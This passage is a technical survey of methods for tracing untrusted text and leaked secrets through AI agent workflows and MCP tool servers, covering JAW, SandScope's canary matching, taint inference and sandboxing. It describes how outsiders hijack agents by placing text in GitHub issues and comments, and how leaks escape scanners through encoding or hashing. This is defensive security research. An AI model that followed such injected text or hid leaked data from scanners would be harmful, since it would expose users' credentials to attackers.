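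The precision figure doesn't measure missed cases. Wang and colleagues compared TaintAWI with four other tools, the best of which found 78 of the 496 cases, but all 496 came from TaintAWI's own reports, so the comparison can't show what TaintAWI missed. Their review of 400 alerts that only the other tools had raised, 100 from each, was a better test. It found 13 real cases that TaintAWI had missed. The other tools raised thousands of such alerts, so if that rate of about 3% held throughout, TaintAWI missed dozens of cases. There may be more that no tool flagged.

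The authors recommend giving the agent only the issue's number and letting it fetch the text with a restricted command. This keeps the stranger's text out of the maintainer's instructions, but the text still enters the model's context as a tool result. A rule that checks only the prompt field would then report nothing.

### JAW: recording the request to the model

*Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces data through to the model request. Its system, JAW, tests workflows on GitHub Actions and on n8n, another automation platform. JAW then tests whether an outsider can take control of the agent, but its prompt-tracing method is useful without that stage.

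JAW first analyses a workflow's code to find an event that would start the agent. It puts a different canary into each text field an outsider could control, such as the body of an issue or comment, and runs the workflow in a test environment with fake credentials. Hooks in the running programs detect when a component reads one of these fields, whether the workflow passes along the event data or the agent fetches the text through GitHub's interface or an MCP tool. JAW can therefore follow an issue that enters as a tool result.

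In JavaScript and Python programs, JAW records which characters of a string came from which field. It updates the record when the program joins strings, cuts them, replaces parts of them or converts them to JSON. For example, if a program keeps only the first half of a comment, JAW shortens the recorded range to match.

The record would be lost when one program passes the text to another, because the second program receives an ordinary string. JAW therefore wraps the text in a temporary marker with an identifier and stores the record separately under that identifier. When the next program reads the text, JAW restores the record and removes the marker before the program's own logic processes the text. The marker usually reaches the next program intact because GitHub's workflow expressions can combine and convert values but have no general function for cutting or rewriting strings.

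Finally, JAW intercepts the call to the model. It hooks the library that makes the call, or lower-level network functions if it cannot hook the library, and saves the system, user and tool messages. It can then identify each piece of outside text in the actual request, along with its role and the text around it. In one workflow that ran Google's Gemini CLI agent, a comment ended up under the heading "User Input", with a warning that the text was untrusted. The agent program combined this prompt with its own safety rules, which a search of the workflow file would not have shown.

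The extra detail makes the analysis slower. JAW's dynamic stage, which also tests what the agent's tools can do, takes an average of 481 seconds and $0.62 in model fees per workflow. TaintAWI analyses a workflow in 0.054 seconds on average, once its descriptions of the actions are ready. JAW's approach is practical because it runs only the workflows in which its static stage, which takes 52 seconds on average, has found a possible route to the agent.

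JAW identified 4,174 of 112,568 GitHub workflows and eight of 9,154 n8n templates as open to hijacking by an outsider. These totals reflect the whole system, including its attack stage, so they do not measure how accurately it traces text. They are also not comparable with TaintAWI's 496, because the two studies used different collections of workflows and JAW includes cases in which an authorised user starts the agent after an outsider has supplied the text.

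JAW's record of a request is the most direct evidence these systems provide of what the model reads, but it covers only the path the test run took. A workflow may build a different prompt for a pull request than for an issue, or add a log only when a build fails. JAW can also lose track of text inside a program in a language it does not instrument, and the request would then contain outside text with no record of its source.

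## Witnesses: finding source data in the output of a run

SandScope plants canaries, collects the text that a model is likely to read, and searches that text for the planted values. Each match becomes a witness, a record that recoverable data from a named source was in a named sink during a run. Data is recoverable if the scanner can get the source's characters back from the output, either by reading them directly or by undoing a simple encoding such as base64. A cryptographic hash of an API key doesn't count as recoverable, because nobody can practically turn it back into the key.

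A witness is evidence of an information flow, but a scan for matches can give false positives and miss real flows.

### Comparing two runs

Suppose a file-reading tool fails and returns the error `Cannot open /home/ana/project/notes.txt`. The server's environment contains `HOME=/home/ana`, so a scanner that searches the error for environment values finds a match. But the tool may have copied the path from the call's arguments without ever reading `HOME`. In that case, the two match only because both contain the path to Ana's home directory.

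A tester can check whether `HOME` affects the result by changing it and repeating the call with everything else the same. If the path in the error changes with the variable, information flows from `HOME` to the result. If the error still contains `/home/ana`, this test gives no evidence of such a flow.

This comparison is also the formal definition of a flow. Let *s* be the value of the source, let *e* stand for everything else that affects the run, such as the other variables, the files and the arguments, and let *f*(*s*, *e*) be the text that arrives at the sink. Information flows from the source to the sink if there are two values *s*₁ and *s*₂, and some *e*, for which

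*f*(*s*₁, *e*) ≠ *f*(*s*₂, *e*)

Security researchers say that a system has noninterference if no such values exist. For programs that can give different outputs for the same input, for example because they use random numbers, the definition compares the probabilities of the possible outputs. In *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014) proved that a flow in this sense is the same as a causal effect in statistics. Someone can therefore look for a flow with a controlled experiment, as a scientist tests a drug by giving it to one group of mice and withholding it from another.

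The definition compares two outputs, and one run supplies only one of them. Tschantz and colleagues also proved that an analyst who can only exchange inputs and outputs with a system, without inspecting or resetting it, can never be certain that a reported flow is real. A program that ignores its inputs could have produced the same outputs, for example because its author typed `/home/ana` into the code.

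A canary match is very unlikely to come from text the author typed into the code, because the tester invented `ENVq7x2Kd90vT` after the code was written. A single canary match is therefore much stronger evidence than the match on `HOME`. It can still mislead if the server stored the value during an earlier call, or if the tester's own script copied the canary from the environment into an argument.

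Repeating the run with a new canary removes most of the remaining doubt. If the new value appears in the same field and the old one is gone, the tester has seen the output change with the source, as the definition requires. If the old value is still there, the server has probably kept a copy. If neither value appears, the second run may have taken a different branch, and the tester needs to find out why before relying on the first match. A new canary does not expose a faulty test script, which will copy the new value just as it copied the old one, so the tester has to check the recorded arguments to rule that out.

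Tschantz and colleagues needed many runs with randomly assigned inputs because they were studying Google's advertisements and could not return Google to an earlier state. Someone testing a tool server can usually restart it with the same files. The tester can't reset an outside weather service, but a change in the weather will not put a new canary into the result, so one repeat is usually enough.

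The two-run definition also covers implicit flows. For example, the weather tool's "Request failed" message depends on the key but contains none of the key's text for a scanner to match. For this reason, the June revision of *MCP-SandboxScan* warns against treating the absence of a witness as evidence that no flow exists.

### Black-box taint inference

The method of inferring a flow from matching text comes from web security. Sekar (2009) named it taint inference in *An Efficient Black-box Technique for Defeating Web Application Attacks*. Label-based taint trackers of the time needed extensive changes to the program, often slowed it to half speed or less, and had to be rebuilt for each programming language. Sekar observed that web applications mostly copy their inputs, taking a value from a form, tidying it a little and inserting it into a database query or system command. A monitor outside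 the application can therefore compare the form input with the query or command and infer where the text came from.

One of Sekar's examples is a flaw in SquirrelMail, a webmail program. An attacker enters `alice, bob; touch /tmp/GotYou` as the recipients of an encrypted message. SquirrelMail builds a command that includes `-r alice@ -r bob;touch /tmp/GotYou@`, and the part after the semicolon runs as a separate command of the attacker's choosing. A search for the exact input would fail because the program added `-r` and `@` around the names. Sekar therefore used approximate matching, based on a measure he called taint distance:

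TD(*s*, *t*) = min ED(*s*, *u*) / D(*s*), over every substring *u* of the output *t*

ED(*s*, *u*) is the edit distance, the lowest total cost of the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the input *s* into *u*. D(*s*) is the cost of deleting all of *s*. A distance of 0 means the output contains the input exactly, and a distance of 1 means the best match is no better than an empty string. If a tool returns the 13-character canary as `ENVq-7x2K-d90v-T`, and each edit costs 1, inserting the three hyphens costs 3 and deleting the canary would cost 13, so the distance is 3/13, or about 0.23. Sekar's system infers a flow when the distance is at or below a threshold. The threshold depends on the lengths of the strings and never exceeds 0.3, and very short inputs must match exactly.

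The system then applies a second test, blocking a command only if the inferred text also breaks a rule about the command's structure, for instance by adding another command. Sekar tested the system on five Java applications with a public collection of attacks. It blocked all 21,416 attacks that led to a malicious database query, 310 of them because it could not parse the query. It raised no false alarms on about 3,800 legitimate requests, many of which the collection's creators had designed to look like attacks. The five applications took 3.5% longer to respond overall.

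SandScope applies the same idea in the return direction, from a server's data to the tool result. The June revision of *MCP-SandboxScan* cites Sekar's work and describes SandScope's matching as deliberately simpler. SandScope searches for exact pieces of the source instead of computing edit distances. This makes a witness easy to check, because the reader can see the same characters in the source and the tool result. But SandScope has no equivalent of Sekar's second test, so it also reports accidental matches.

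Sekar expected taint inference to miss data that an application transforms heavily, or stores and retrieves during a later request, and tool servers do both. An attacker can also exploit the matching rules. *Joza* (Naderi-Afooshteh, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues, 2015) presents attacks that defeated existing taint inference systems, and combines two kinds of inference to resist them. This weakness matters most when the tool's author is malicious, because a developer who leaks a key through a careless error message has no reason to disguise it.

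### The matching algorithm

SandScope compares every source with every sink. The following pseudocode combines the January rules with the additions in the June revision:

```
find_witness(source, sink):
    s = source without spaces at either end
    snippets = s, prefixes of s, suffixes of s, middle of s
    drop snippets shorter than 4 characters

    if sink contains any snippet:
        return the snippet and "exact"

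    remove separators from sink and from each snippet
    if the shortened sink contains any shortened snippet:
        return the snippet and "separator-normalised"

    for each decoder in base64, hex, ROT13:
        text = the original sink after decoding
        if text contains any original snippet:
            return the snippet and the decoder's name

    return nothing
```

The algorithm searches for snippets as well as the whole source because tools often return only part of what they read. A file tool may return the first page of a document, and an error message may cut off a long value.

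The January prototype used the full source, fixed-length prefixes of longer sources and, for sources of more than 48 characters, a window of up to 24 characters from the middle. It discarded snippets of fewer than 4 characters. The June revision added suffixes, the search without separators and the three decoders. Separators are characters such as hyphens or spaces that a program may insert to break up a long value. Hex writes each byte as two characters from 0–9 and a–f, and ROT13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet.

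Decoding the output is more reliable than encoding the source and searching for the result. Base64 converts three bytes at a time into four characters, so the encoded form of a key depends on what comes before it. If a tool encodes `key=` and the key together, the key starts partway through a group of three bytes and its encoded form changes. Decoding the complete output string gives the original key either way.

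In the January version, SandScope stopped after the first match for a given source and sink, so a value that appeared five times in one field produced one record. It labelled a match high confidence if it covered the full source or a long window, and low confidence if it was short or covered only a prefix. These rules conflict when a short source appears in full. In one of the January case studies, the five-character environment value `hello` matched completely, but a greeting in the tool's own text would have matched too.

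### A 60-character token

To see what the algorithm finds, suppose a tester puts this 60-character token in the environment:

```
ENVk3Qz8Lw9Tn4Rb7XcM2pVh6Js5Yd8GfW1uKa3Zr7Nq0BtE4xH6mDy9Cs2P
```

If the prefix and suffix snippets have 16 characters each, the prefix covers characters 1–16 and the suffix covers characters 45–60. The 24-character middle window covers characters 19–42.

| What the tool returns | Outcome | Reason |
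|---|---|---|
| The whole token | Found | Matches the full source |
| Characters 1–20 | Found | Contains the prefix |
| Characters 41–60 | Found | Contains the suffix |
| Characters 1–12 | Missed | Shorter than the prefix |
| Characters 17–36 | Missed | Contains no complete snippet |
| The token with a hyphen after every fifth character | Found | Matches once the hyphens are gone |
| Base64, starting `RU5WazNR` | Found | Matches after decoding |
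| Hex, starting `454e566b3351` | Found | Matches after decoding |
| ROT13, starting `RAIx3Dm8Yj` | Found | Matches after decoding |
| A SHA-256 hash of the token | Missed | No decoder can recover the token |

With the same snippet lengths, the January rules would find only the first two.

Sampling snippets from a source can miss an extract, as it did with characters 17–36. The tool returned a third of the token, more than enough to recognise by eye, but the extract contains no complete snippet. Searching for all 45 of the token's 16-character substrings would find any extract of at least 16 characters. This would take little computation for one token but a lot for a folder of large files, and it would make accidental matches more likely.

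Encodings can also be combined. If a tool encodes the token in base64 twice, a scanner that decodes it once gets another base64 string and finds no match. Decoding repeatedly would help, but a program can also compress or encrypt data, and compression may not be intended to hide anything.

### Finding the hash with a second run

The tester can also detect the hash by applying the two-run definition, running the tool twice with different tokens and keeping everything else the same. The two results contain different hashes, which shows that the result depends on the token even if the tester doesn't know which calculation the tool performed.

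*Privacy oracle* (2008) used this idea to test applications that send user information over a network. Its system changed an application's inputs and looked for corresponding changes in the network traffic. Taint inference instead compares an input with an output, so it works only when the two look alike.

Outputs also change for reasons unrelated to the source data. In *Obfuscation-Resilient Privacy Leak Detection for Mobile Apps Through Differential Analysis*, Continella, Fratantonio and colleagues (2017) studied this problem in Android apps, whose traffic is full of timestamps, random identifiers and encrypted values. When they simply compared runs of popular apps, 82.1% of the apps produced traffic that varied even though no private value had changed.

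AGRIGENTO removes much of the variation between runs. It replays the same timestamps, fixes the random numbers and records what the app encrypts through Android's own functions. It reruns the app until several runs in a row produce nothing new, and only then changes a private value, such as the phone's identifier. It treats any remaining unexplained difference as a possible leak.

AGRIGENTO flagged 46 of the 100 most popular free apps in Google's store in July 2016. Continella and colleagues checked these by hand and judged 42 to be real leaks and the other four likely false alarms. Of the 42, 31 sent some private value in plain text, so a search for plain values would have missed the other 11, which sent such values only in encrypted, hashed or otherwise disguised form. One advertising library hashed the phone's identifier, combined the hash with a random key, encoded the result in base64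 and then encrypted it.

Comparing runs is less reliable for identifying the source. When the researchers changed one type of private data at a time, AGRIGENTO found no real leaks of the user's contacts but raised 13 false alarms for them. The apps' traffic had varied for some other reason, and the system attributed the variation to the value the researchers had just changed. A canary match identifies its source directly but, unlike a comparison of runs, fails when the program transforms the text.

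AGRIGENTO needed an average of 98 minutes per app because each run lasted ten minutes. Many tool calls finish in seconds, so repeating them takes much less time. A tester could use canary matching first and then compare repeated runs for tools that hash or compress data. Tools that return live data, such as the weather, would still need a recorded reply from the outside service, because otherwise any change in that data would look like a leak.

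### How often text matches by chance

Short snippets can appear in a result by accident. The expected number of accidental matches for one random snippet is

(*N* − *k* + 1) / *A*^*k*

where *N* is the length of the output, *k* is the length of the snippet and *A* is the number of characters in the alphabet. A snippet of *k* characters can start at *N* − *k* + 1 positions in the output. At each position, the probability that a random snippet matches is 1/*A*^*k*.

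Take an output of 10,000 characters and an alphabet of 36, which covers lower-case letters and digits. For a four-character snippet, the formula gives 9,997/1,679,616, or about 0.006. If the scanner searches for 100 such snippets, it should expect about 0.6 accidental matches in that single output. Slightly longer snippets make a large difference:

| Snippet length | Expected matches for one snippet | Expected matches for 100 snippets |
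|---|---|---|
| 4 characters | 0.006 | 0.6 |
| 6 characters | 0.0000046 | 0.00046 |
| 8 characters | 0.0000000035 | 0.00000035 |

The formula applies only if the snippet is random, but the output can be anything, including ordinary English. The formula therefore works well for canaries, which the tester generates at random. If the output contains characters outside the alphabet, the true figure is even lower.

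Matching on real values works badly because they are often ordinary words. The value in `USER=root` is four characters long, enough to pass the January minimum, so it will match any result that mentions the root directory. Files cause the same problem because many start alike, for example with a licence notice or a common import statement. If a tool returns a different file with the same opening lines, the scanner can report the wrong source.

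The decoders add accidental matches because they give the scanner more text to search. ROT13 turns `terraform`, a widely used infrastructure tool, into `greensbez`. With a four-character minimum, the setting `COLOUR=green` would match any result that mentions `terraform`.

If canaries all start with the same label, a match on a short prefix may not identify which one was found. SandScope's environment canaries in the June study began with the 15-character label `MCP_ENV_CANARY_`, so a match on a prefix of 15 characters or fewer would show only that some environment canary was present. Putting the random part first avoids this.

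The same problem was harder for Sekar because approximate matching accepts many variants of each input. He found no practical formula for the probability of an accidental match, so he estimated it by generating random strings. For an input and an output of 8 characters each, and a distance threshold of 0.33, the probability was about 1 in 10 million. With an alphabet of 40 characters, the probability of an exact match would be about 1 in 6.6 trillion, so tolerating small edits made accidental matches several hundred thousand times more likely. An output ten times as long raised the probability roughly tenfold. Sekar set the thresholds to keep the estimated rate at or below 1 in 10,000, but he assumed that every character was equally likely, which is not true of real form fields and database queries.

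### The January micro-benchmark

*MCP-SandboxScan* tested the January matching rules on small programs that returned an environment token in different ways. The benchmark had eight modes:

| What happened in the test | Did SandScope report a flow? |
|---|---|
| The tool returned the token unchanged | Yes |
| The tool split the token across several fields | Yes |
| The tool encoded the token in base64 | No |
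| The tool returned only the start of the token | No |
| The tool put the token in a metadata field | No |
| A short token coincided with harmless text | Yes, wrongly |
| The output contained noise and the token was long | No |
| The tester set no environment value | No |

The first five modes all returned the token in some form, and SandScope detected two of them. It missed the base64 token because the January version had no decoders, and the metadata token because of its filter on status and identifier fields. The short-token mode produced a false positive, as expected from the arithmetic above, and the paper recommends longer snippets or a better matching strategy.

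The miss on the truncated token is odd because the January rules included prefixes, and a tool that returns the start of a token returns a prefix. The same rules matched a fragment in the split test. The truncated piece may have been shorter than the shortest prefix snippet, like characters 1–12 in the example above. The token may also have been too short for the program to generate a prefix. The paper doesn't give the length of the prefixes or of the remaining piece, and says only that truncation can cause false negatives.

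The paper lists an expected outcome for each mode, and SandScope matched all of them, including the expected misses. The benchmark is useful for describing known behaviour, but eight hand-made cases cannot show how often a real server would truncate or encode a secret.

The January paper also compared SandScope with a simple static scan that searched a tool's compiled program for suspicious strings. In one test, the tool read a secret from a file and returned it. SandScope detected the flow, but the static scan missed it because the secret was only in the file, not in the program. The result supports running the tool, but a static analyser that follows data through the code might have found the path without knowing the secret's value.

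### The seven-transform test

The June revision tested its larger set of matching rules on seven forms of a planted value, and SandScope found all seven:

| Form of the value | How SandScope matched it |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | Exact search |
| Prefix and suffix only | Exact search |
| Suffix only | Exact search |
| ROT13 | ROT13 decoder |
| Hex | Hex decoder |
| Base64 | Base64 decoder |
| Broken into chunks | Search without separators |

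Exact search was enough for the first three forms, and each of the other four had a matching step designed for it. The test confirms that those steps work on the chosen examples, but it provides little evidence about other transformations because the developer knew which ones the test would contain. A fairer test would have another person choose the transformations without seeing the list of decoders.

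The improvement on base64 is still useful because programs often use base64 to put binary data into text. ROT13 is a less obvious choice, since few programs use it except as a joke or a light disguise. Percent-encoding, which replaces certain characters in web addresses with codes such as `%2F`, is probably more common in tool results, but SandScope has no decoder for it. Percent-encoding leaves alphanumeric canaries unchanged, but it can change a real password with several punctuation marks, and the scanner would then have to match a piece between two of the marks.

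Changes of case are also likely to cause misses. If a tool converts a repository name to lower case before putting it in an error message, an exact search for a canary containing capital letters fails. Sekar handled this by ignoring case during the search. SandScope's June description includes no such step, so a tester who expects changes of case should use canaries made only of lower-case letters and digits.

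### The 30-program controlled test

The June revision also ran SandScope on 30 small programs in several languages, for which the authors knew the correct answers:

| | SandScope reported a flow | SandScope reported no flow |
|---|---|---|
| The program had a flow | 16 | 2 |
| The program had no flow | 0 | 12 |

Precision is the share of reported flows that are real, here 16 out of 16, or 1.000. Recall is the share of real flows that the scanner reports, here 16 out of 18, or 0.889.

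Both misses were network-intent cases. The programs imitated beacons, which malware uses to contact a server that its operator controls. Recognising an attempted connection is a different task from finding a planted value in a tool result, so the misses provide little evidence about the matching algorithm. They still lower the recall figure, which combines the two tasks. Measuring how well SandScope finds leaked environment or file data would require separate scores for those sources.

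The same people wrote the scanner and its test programs, so the test shares a weakness with the transform test. People who write both tend to put the leaks where the scanner looks. The programs also had known entry points and needed no accounts or outside services, unlike many real tool servers.

The scanner produced no false positives, but it was tested for them on only 12 programs. Even if those programs had been a random sample of harmless tools, a scanner that wrongly flags 22% of harmless tools would pass all 12 about one time in twenty. The result also depends on what the tester plants, since the January benchmark had already produced a false positive when the source was a short token. Long random canaries should keep accidental matches very rare, but the score does not apply to a scan that searches for a machine's ordinary settings.

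## Running real tool servers: coverage and observed witnesses

A published tool server is harder to test than the small programs in SandScope's controlled test because a scanner has to install the code, start it, choose which tools to call and make up arguments for them. It can search only the output of those calls. The June revision of *MCP-SandboxScan* reports how far SandScope got with 100 repositories.

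### Code that does not run

A tool named `read_report` might return part of a project report. If the caller sets `verbose` to true, it also returns the server's environment variables for debugging. A scanner that calls the tool without `verbose` gets only the report text and reports no environment flow. Better matching rules would not help, because the line that leaks the variables never ran.

Trying every combination of options soon becomes impractical. Ten true-or-false options have 1,024 combinations, and a tool's behaviour may also depend on the files present, earlier calls and the replies of outside services. If a scan produces no witness, the tester knows only that the matching rules found nothing in the output of those calls. There may be no leak, the leaking code may not have run, or it may have changed the data so much that the rules couldn't match it, as with the hashed token in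 the previous section.

Some leaks require several tool calls in the right order. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes one in Anthropic's tool server for Git (CVE-2026-27735). The tool `git_add` accepted file paths that led out of the repository, so it could copy a private key from elsewhere on the computer into Git's database. The key's text reached the model only when a second tool, `git_diff_staged`, displayed the changes. A scanner that called each tool once, with `git_diff_staged` before `git_add`, would have missed the leak. Anthropic's fix passes the paths to Git's command-line program, which rejects any outside the repository.

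### Running a tool in WebAssembly

SandScope can run a tool in two ways. The first uses WebAssembly with WASI, the interface through which a WebAssembly program reaches files and other outside resources. According to WASI's *Security*, a program starts with no access to the outside world and can use only what the host grants it. In WASI P1, the runtime opens certain directories before the program starts, and the program cannot request others.

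A tester can therefore grant one directory of canary files and a list of planted environment variables, so the only files and variables the tool can leak are test data. SandScope also limits how much output it keeps, so a tool cannot overwhelm the scanner by printing endlessly.

This protection depends on the runtime that enforces the grants. The Node.js documentation warns that programs can escape the file restrictions in its WASI implementation. A tester who scans hostile code needs a runtime in which such an escape counts as a security flaw.

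The larger obstacle is that most servers are ordinary Node or Python programs, which made up 97% of the servers that Huang, Tang and colleagues could run. To use the WebAssembly route, someone has to compile the server to WebAssembly or write an adapter. The resulting program may behave differently from the one people install, for example because it cannot start other programs.

### Running an unmodified server

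The second route starts the server with its normal command and exchanges MCP messages with it over stdio. This tests the program that users run, with its real libraries, but the program also gets the tester's access to the computer. An MCP message specifies which tool to call but does not restrict what the server's process does while handling the call. Installing the server is also risky, because a package can contain scripts that run during installation.

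An untrusted server therefore needs a separate sandbox, such as a container or a virtual machine. The tester has to configure the sandbox so that the server can reach the planted files but not the real ones. If the sandbox also blocks the planted files, the scan will find nothing and the result will be meaningless.

Huang, Tang and colleagues checked containment with three runs per case. Their system, MCP-FSD, infers which files a tool normally needs and plants a fake credential outside them. In the first run, a malicious call without a sandbox must return the credential. In the second, an ordinary call must still work inside the sandbox. In the third, MCP-FSD repeats the malicious call inside the sandbox, and the call must not return the credential. For `git_add`, the third run ended in a permission error.

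They counted a vulnerable case only if it passed this test, so all 150 confirmed cases passed. They conclude that operating-system isolation reliably contains such leaks without disrupting normal use, but these cases show only that containment can work. They don't show how often the same method would break a useful tool or fail to stop a leak.

*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents mcp-sec-audit, which runs a server in a Docker container and monitors it through eBPF, a Linux feature for observing programs from within the kernel. It records the files the server opens, its network connections and the system calls it makes. A tester could use this record to see that a tool read a private file even if the result contained none of the file's text, but would still need to search the output to find out whether the text reached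 the model.

Their approach requires Linux and a container image that the tester builds by hand. The container needs elevated privileges, which make it a weaker barrier against hostile code. In a trial, the dynamic analysis flagged all nine deliberately vulnerable servers. But five of them with different flaws, including a deceptive package name and outdated dependencies, received the same risk score of 60.7 out of 100. The score probably reflected activity the five had in common, and the trial included no harmless servers for comparison.

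### Choosing tools

SandScope first runs a shallow scan to check whether a server can start and complete a basic MCP session. If it can, SandScope moves on to targeted exploration. It ranks the server's tools by name, description and input schema, skips those that appear destructive, and fills in arguments for the rest based on each argument's type.

The Dart programming language project, for example, publishes a file system server with the tools `readFile` and `deleteFile`. A scanner looking for leaks should rank `readFile` highly because it takes a path and returns a file. `deleteFile` also takes a path, but the scanner should skip it because its name and description both refer to deletion.

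Dart's server also labels the first tool as read-only and the second as destructive, using optional fields that MCP calls annotations. Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledges that many servers omit them. The protocol's default is to assume that an unlabelled tool may be destructive, so a scanner that followed it would skip every tool on such a server. A server can also mark a tool as read-only and still delete files when someone calls it, and the tool's name and description can be just as misleading. Skipping tools that look destructive will prevent some accidents, but the tester should still give the server only disposable data.

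The exclusion also reduces coverage. A deletion tool can leak data in its reply or error message like any other tool, and a scanner that never calls it will miss the leak.

### Filling in a schema by hand

Suppose the `read_report` tool publishes this definition:

```json
{
  "name": "read_report",
  "description": "Read part of a project report.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
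      "path": {"type": "string"},
      "max_lines": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1},
      "format": {"type": "string", "enum": ["text", "json"]},
      "verbose": {"type": "boolean"}
    },
    "required": ["path", "max_lines", "format"]
  }
}
```

A tester who wants the smallest useful call can go through the properties in order:

| Argument | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `path` | `reports/canary.txt` | The name suggests a file, so the tester chooses a planted one |
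| `max_lines` | `1` | This is the smallest number the schema allows |
| `format` | `text` | This is the first permitted value |
| `verbose` | Left out | The schema does not require it |

The call returns only the first line of the planted file, so the scanner can report a witness with a file source only if the canary is on that line. It misses a canary on the second line, even though the tool would return it if the call requested two lines. The call also omits `verbose`, so the environment variables stay hidden. A second call with `max_lines` set to 100 and `verbose` set to true would expose both the second line and the environment variables.

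A type alone is often too little information. For example, the schema accepts any string as the path, so the tester has to infer from the word `path` that the tool needs an existing file.

Of the 150 cases that MCP-FSD confirmed, 144 needed only a plain path as input. The other six needed the path inside a valid file, such as a Word document or a 3D model, because the tool would otherwise have rejected the input before reaching the vulnerable code.

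*ToFu* (2026) describes a more thorough search. A language model writes initial arguments that fit the schema, and the Atheris fuzzer then varies them, using feedback about which parts of the program have run. For `read_report`, that feedback would show that `verbose` led to new code, so the fuzzer would keep exploring the option. *ToFu* can also create PDFs, spreadsheets and archives for tools that expect them. This approach needs many more calls than SandScope's and a way to observe which branches the program runs. It also assumes that the tool already works in the test environment, which was not true of most repositories in SandScope's study.

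### How many repositories ran

SandScope could resolve 91 of the 100 repositories. Their shallow scans ended as follows:

| Outcome | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Failed to build | 19 |
| Failed at startup | 31 |
| Failed on a call or timed out | 6 |
| Completed the scan | 35 |

More than half of the 91 therefore failed before any tool call could be tested. Such failures are common in MCP software. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026), a classification of reported problems, includes 49 issues with missing or incompatible dependencies and 16 with building, packaging or deploying servers. Most servers also require proprietary API keys or third-party services, according to *LiveMCPBench* (2025). That benchmark started with 5,588 server configurations and ended with 70 servers that worked without such keys and met its other requirements.

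SandScope's corpus contains both dedicated MCP servers and repositories that are only related to MCP. A dedicated server is supposed to start and answer calls, so a failed scan usually points to a missing key, dependency or setting. A related repository may hold a client library or a collection of examples, with no single server to start, so a failed scan may reveal nothing about a server's safety or quality. The overall rate of 35 in 91 is therefore a poor estimate of how many dedicated servers a scanner can run.

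Success also varies by programming language. Among 7,222 local open-source servers, Huang, Tang and colleagues started 86.3% of those written in Python and 72.7% of those written for Node, but only 34.2% for C#, 23.5% for Go and 11.9% for Rust. Starting a server is easier than completing a tool call, so these rates are not directly comparable with SandScope's. Servers already online need no installation, but *Exposed by Design* (2026) could run its full set of tests on only 414 of 640 internet-facing servers. The others rejected every probe, sent replies in the wrong format or had gone offline.

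SandScope's results cover only the servers that were easy enough to run, and these are probably less risky than the ones that failed. A server that needs a valid database password is hard to run with canaries, and it usually has more to leak than a calculator that starts without any settings.

### What the 60 witnesses count

Of the 35 repositories that completed the shallow scan, 33 ran again under targeted exploration. SandScope recorded 60 witnesses in 12 of them, which is 36% of the explored repositories and 13% of the 91 that SandScope could resolve. These 12 repositories returned planted data in text that a host would normally give to the model. Twelve is a minimum for this corpus, and neither percentage estimates how common such flows are among tool servers in general.

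The 60 witnesses may also come from fewer than 60 distinct faults. If a server returns the same canary through several tools, or in several fields of one result, a single faulty function may have produced more than one witness.

The study's results table does not divide the 60 witnesses by source class. An environment or file canary in a result shows that the server exposed ambient data, meaning data its process could already access before the call. An argument canary shows only that the server repeated something the caller had sent. Without a breakdown, it is unknown how many witnesses exposed ambient data or how many repositories those witnesses came from, so the results do not support a claim that 12 of 33 servers leaked secrets.

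### Three anonymised cases

The study describes three repositories in more detail. In the first, a tool returned a canary SandScope had planted in the server's environment. The scanner uses different canaries for arguments, so the tool was not just echoing the caller's input. A real API key in the same environment variable could have reached the host the same way. The case confirms that at least one real server returned ambient data, though it doesn't establish that the variable would normally contain a secret.

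The second case is the code-repository tool described earlier, which repeated a made-up argument in its error message. Such echoes are easy to produce by accident. Model Context Protocol's TypeScript SDK catches almost any exception from a tool and puts the exception's message into a result that the model reads, according to *Errors* in the SDK's documentation. The protocol's developers have also proposed returning input-validation errors this way.

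An echo can appear beside data that the caller did not supply. In one of the SDK's examples, a request for a missing note named `drafts` produces the message `No note with id "drafts". Known ids: welcome`, which repeats the argument and then reveals the name of another note on the server. If a tester had used a canary as the requested name, SandScope would match it in the first sentence but find nothing in the second unless the tester had also planted a canary among the stored names. A reader who dismisses the finding as a harmless echo without checking the whole message could therefore miss the other data.

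SandScope observed the server in the third repository making outbound connections that its developers had not expected from the tool descriptions, including one to a browser-support host. The same server's configuration text, mentioned in the section on sources, did not count as a witness. The connections are evidence of what the server did, but they don't show that private data left the computer.

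SandScope withholds the repositories' names because its three cases are meant to illustrate types of evidence, not to report vulnerabilities in particular projects. This protects the projects' users but prevents other researchers from checking the cases independently.

### Declared and observed network use

SandScope also labels what tools appear able to do, based on their names, descriptions, schemas and other repository data. This does not require running a server, so the labels cover more of the corpus than the witnesses do. SandScope recovered information on 1,127 tools from 71 repositories and gave 886 of the tools (79%) at least one security-sensitive label. Because these labels are so common, they do little to narrow a search for dangerous tools. A label identifies an ability that an attacker might misuse, but is not evidence of a flaw.

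For the 33 explored repositories, the study compared declared network use with the network activity that SandScope observed:

| | Activity observed | No activity observed |
|---|---|---|
| **Network use declared** | 5 | 14 |
| **Network use not declared** | 4 | 10 |

SandScope recorded network activity in 5 of the 19 repositories that declared network use (26%) and in 4 of the 14 that did not (29%). In this small sample, a declaration did not help predict whether a short scan would record network activity.

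The 14 repositories with declared but unobserved activity may have accurate descriptions. A weather tool that rejects a made-up city before contacting its service will produce no network activity, even if it normally uses the network. SandScope may also have called a different tool from the one that needs a connection. For the same reasons, the ten repositories in the last cell may use the network under other conditions.

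The four repositories where SandScope recorded undeclared activity are more informative. Their developers didn't necessarily hide anything, since a library may have checked for updates or the server may have downloaded a component when it started. Comparing declared and recorded activity can identify descriptions that need correcting, but it can't measure how often servers use the network or how many developers misdescribe their servers.

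A WASI component, the newer format for WebAssembly programs, lists network access as a separate import and cannot open a network connection without it. A reviewer can inspect the list of imports before running the component, and the runtime enforces it. An MCP tool description does not limit the server's network access, so an operator who needs to prevent outbound connections has to block them with a sandbox or a firewall.

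## Static analysis: tracing tool results back through source code

More than half of the repositories that SandScope resolved failed before it could test a tool call. A static analyser can still examine them because it reads source code and does not need a working server, a valid password or plausible arguments.

### A path and a witness

A simplified version of the `read_report` tool from the previous section might look like this:

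```python
def read_report(path, max_lines, verbose=False):
    text = read_lines(path, max_lines)
    if verbose:
        text += str(dict(os.environ))
    return text
```

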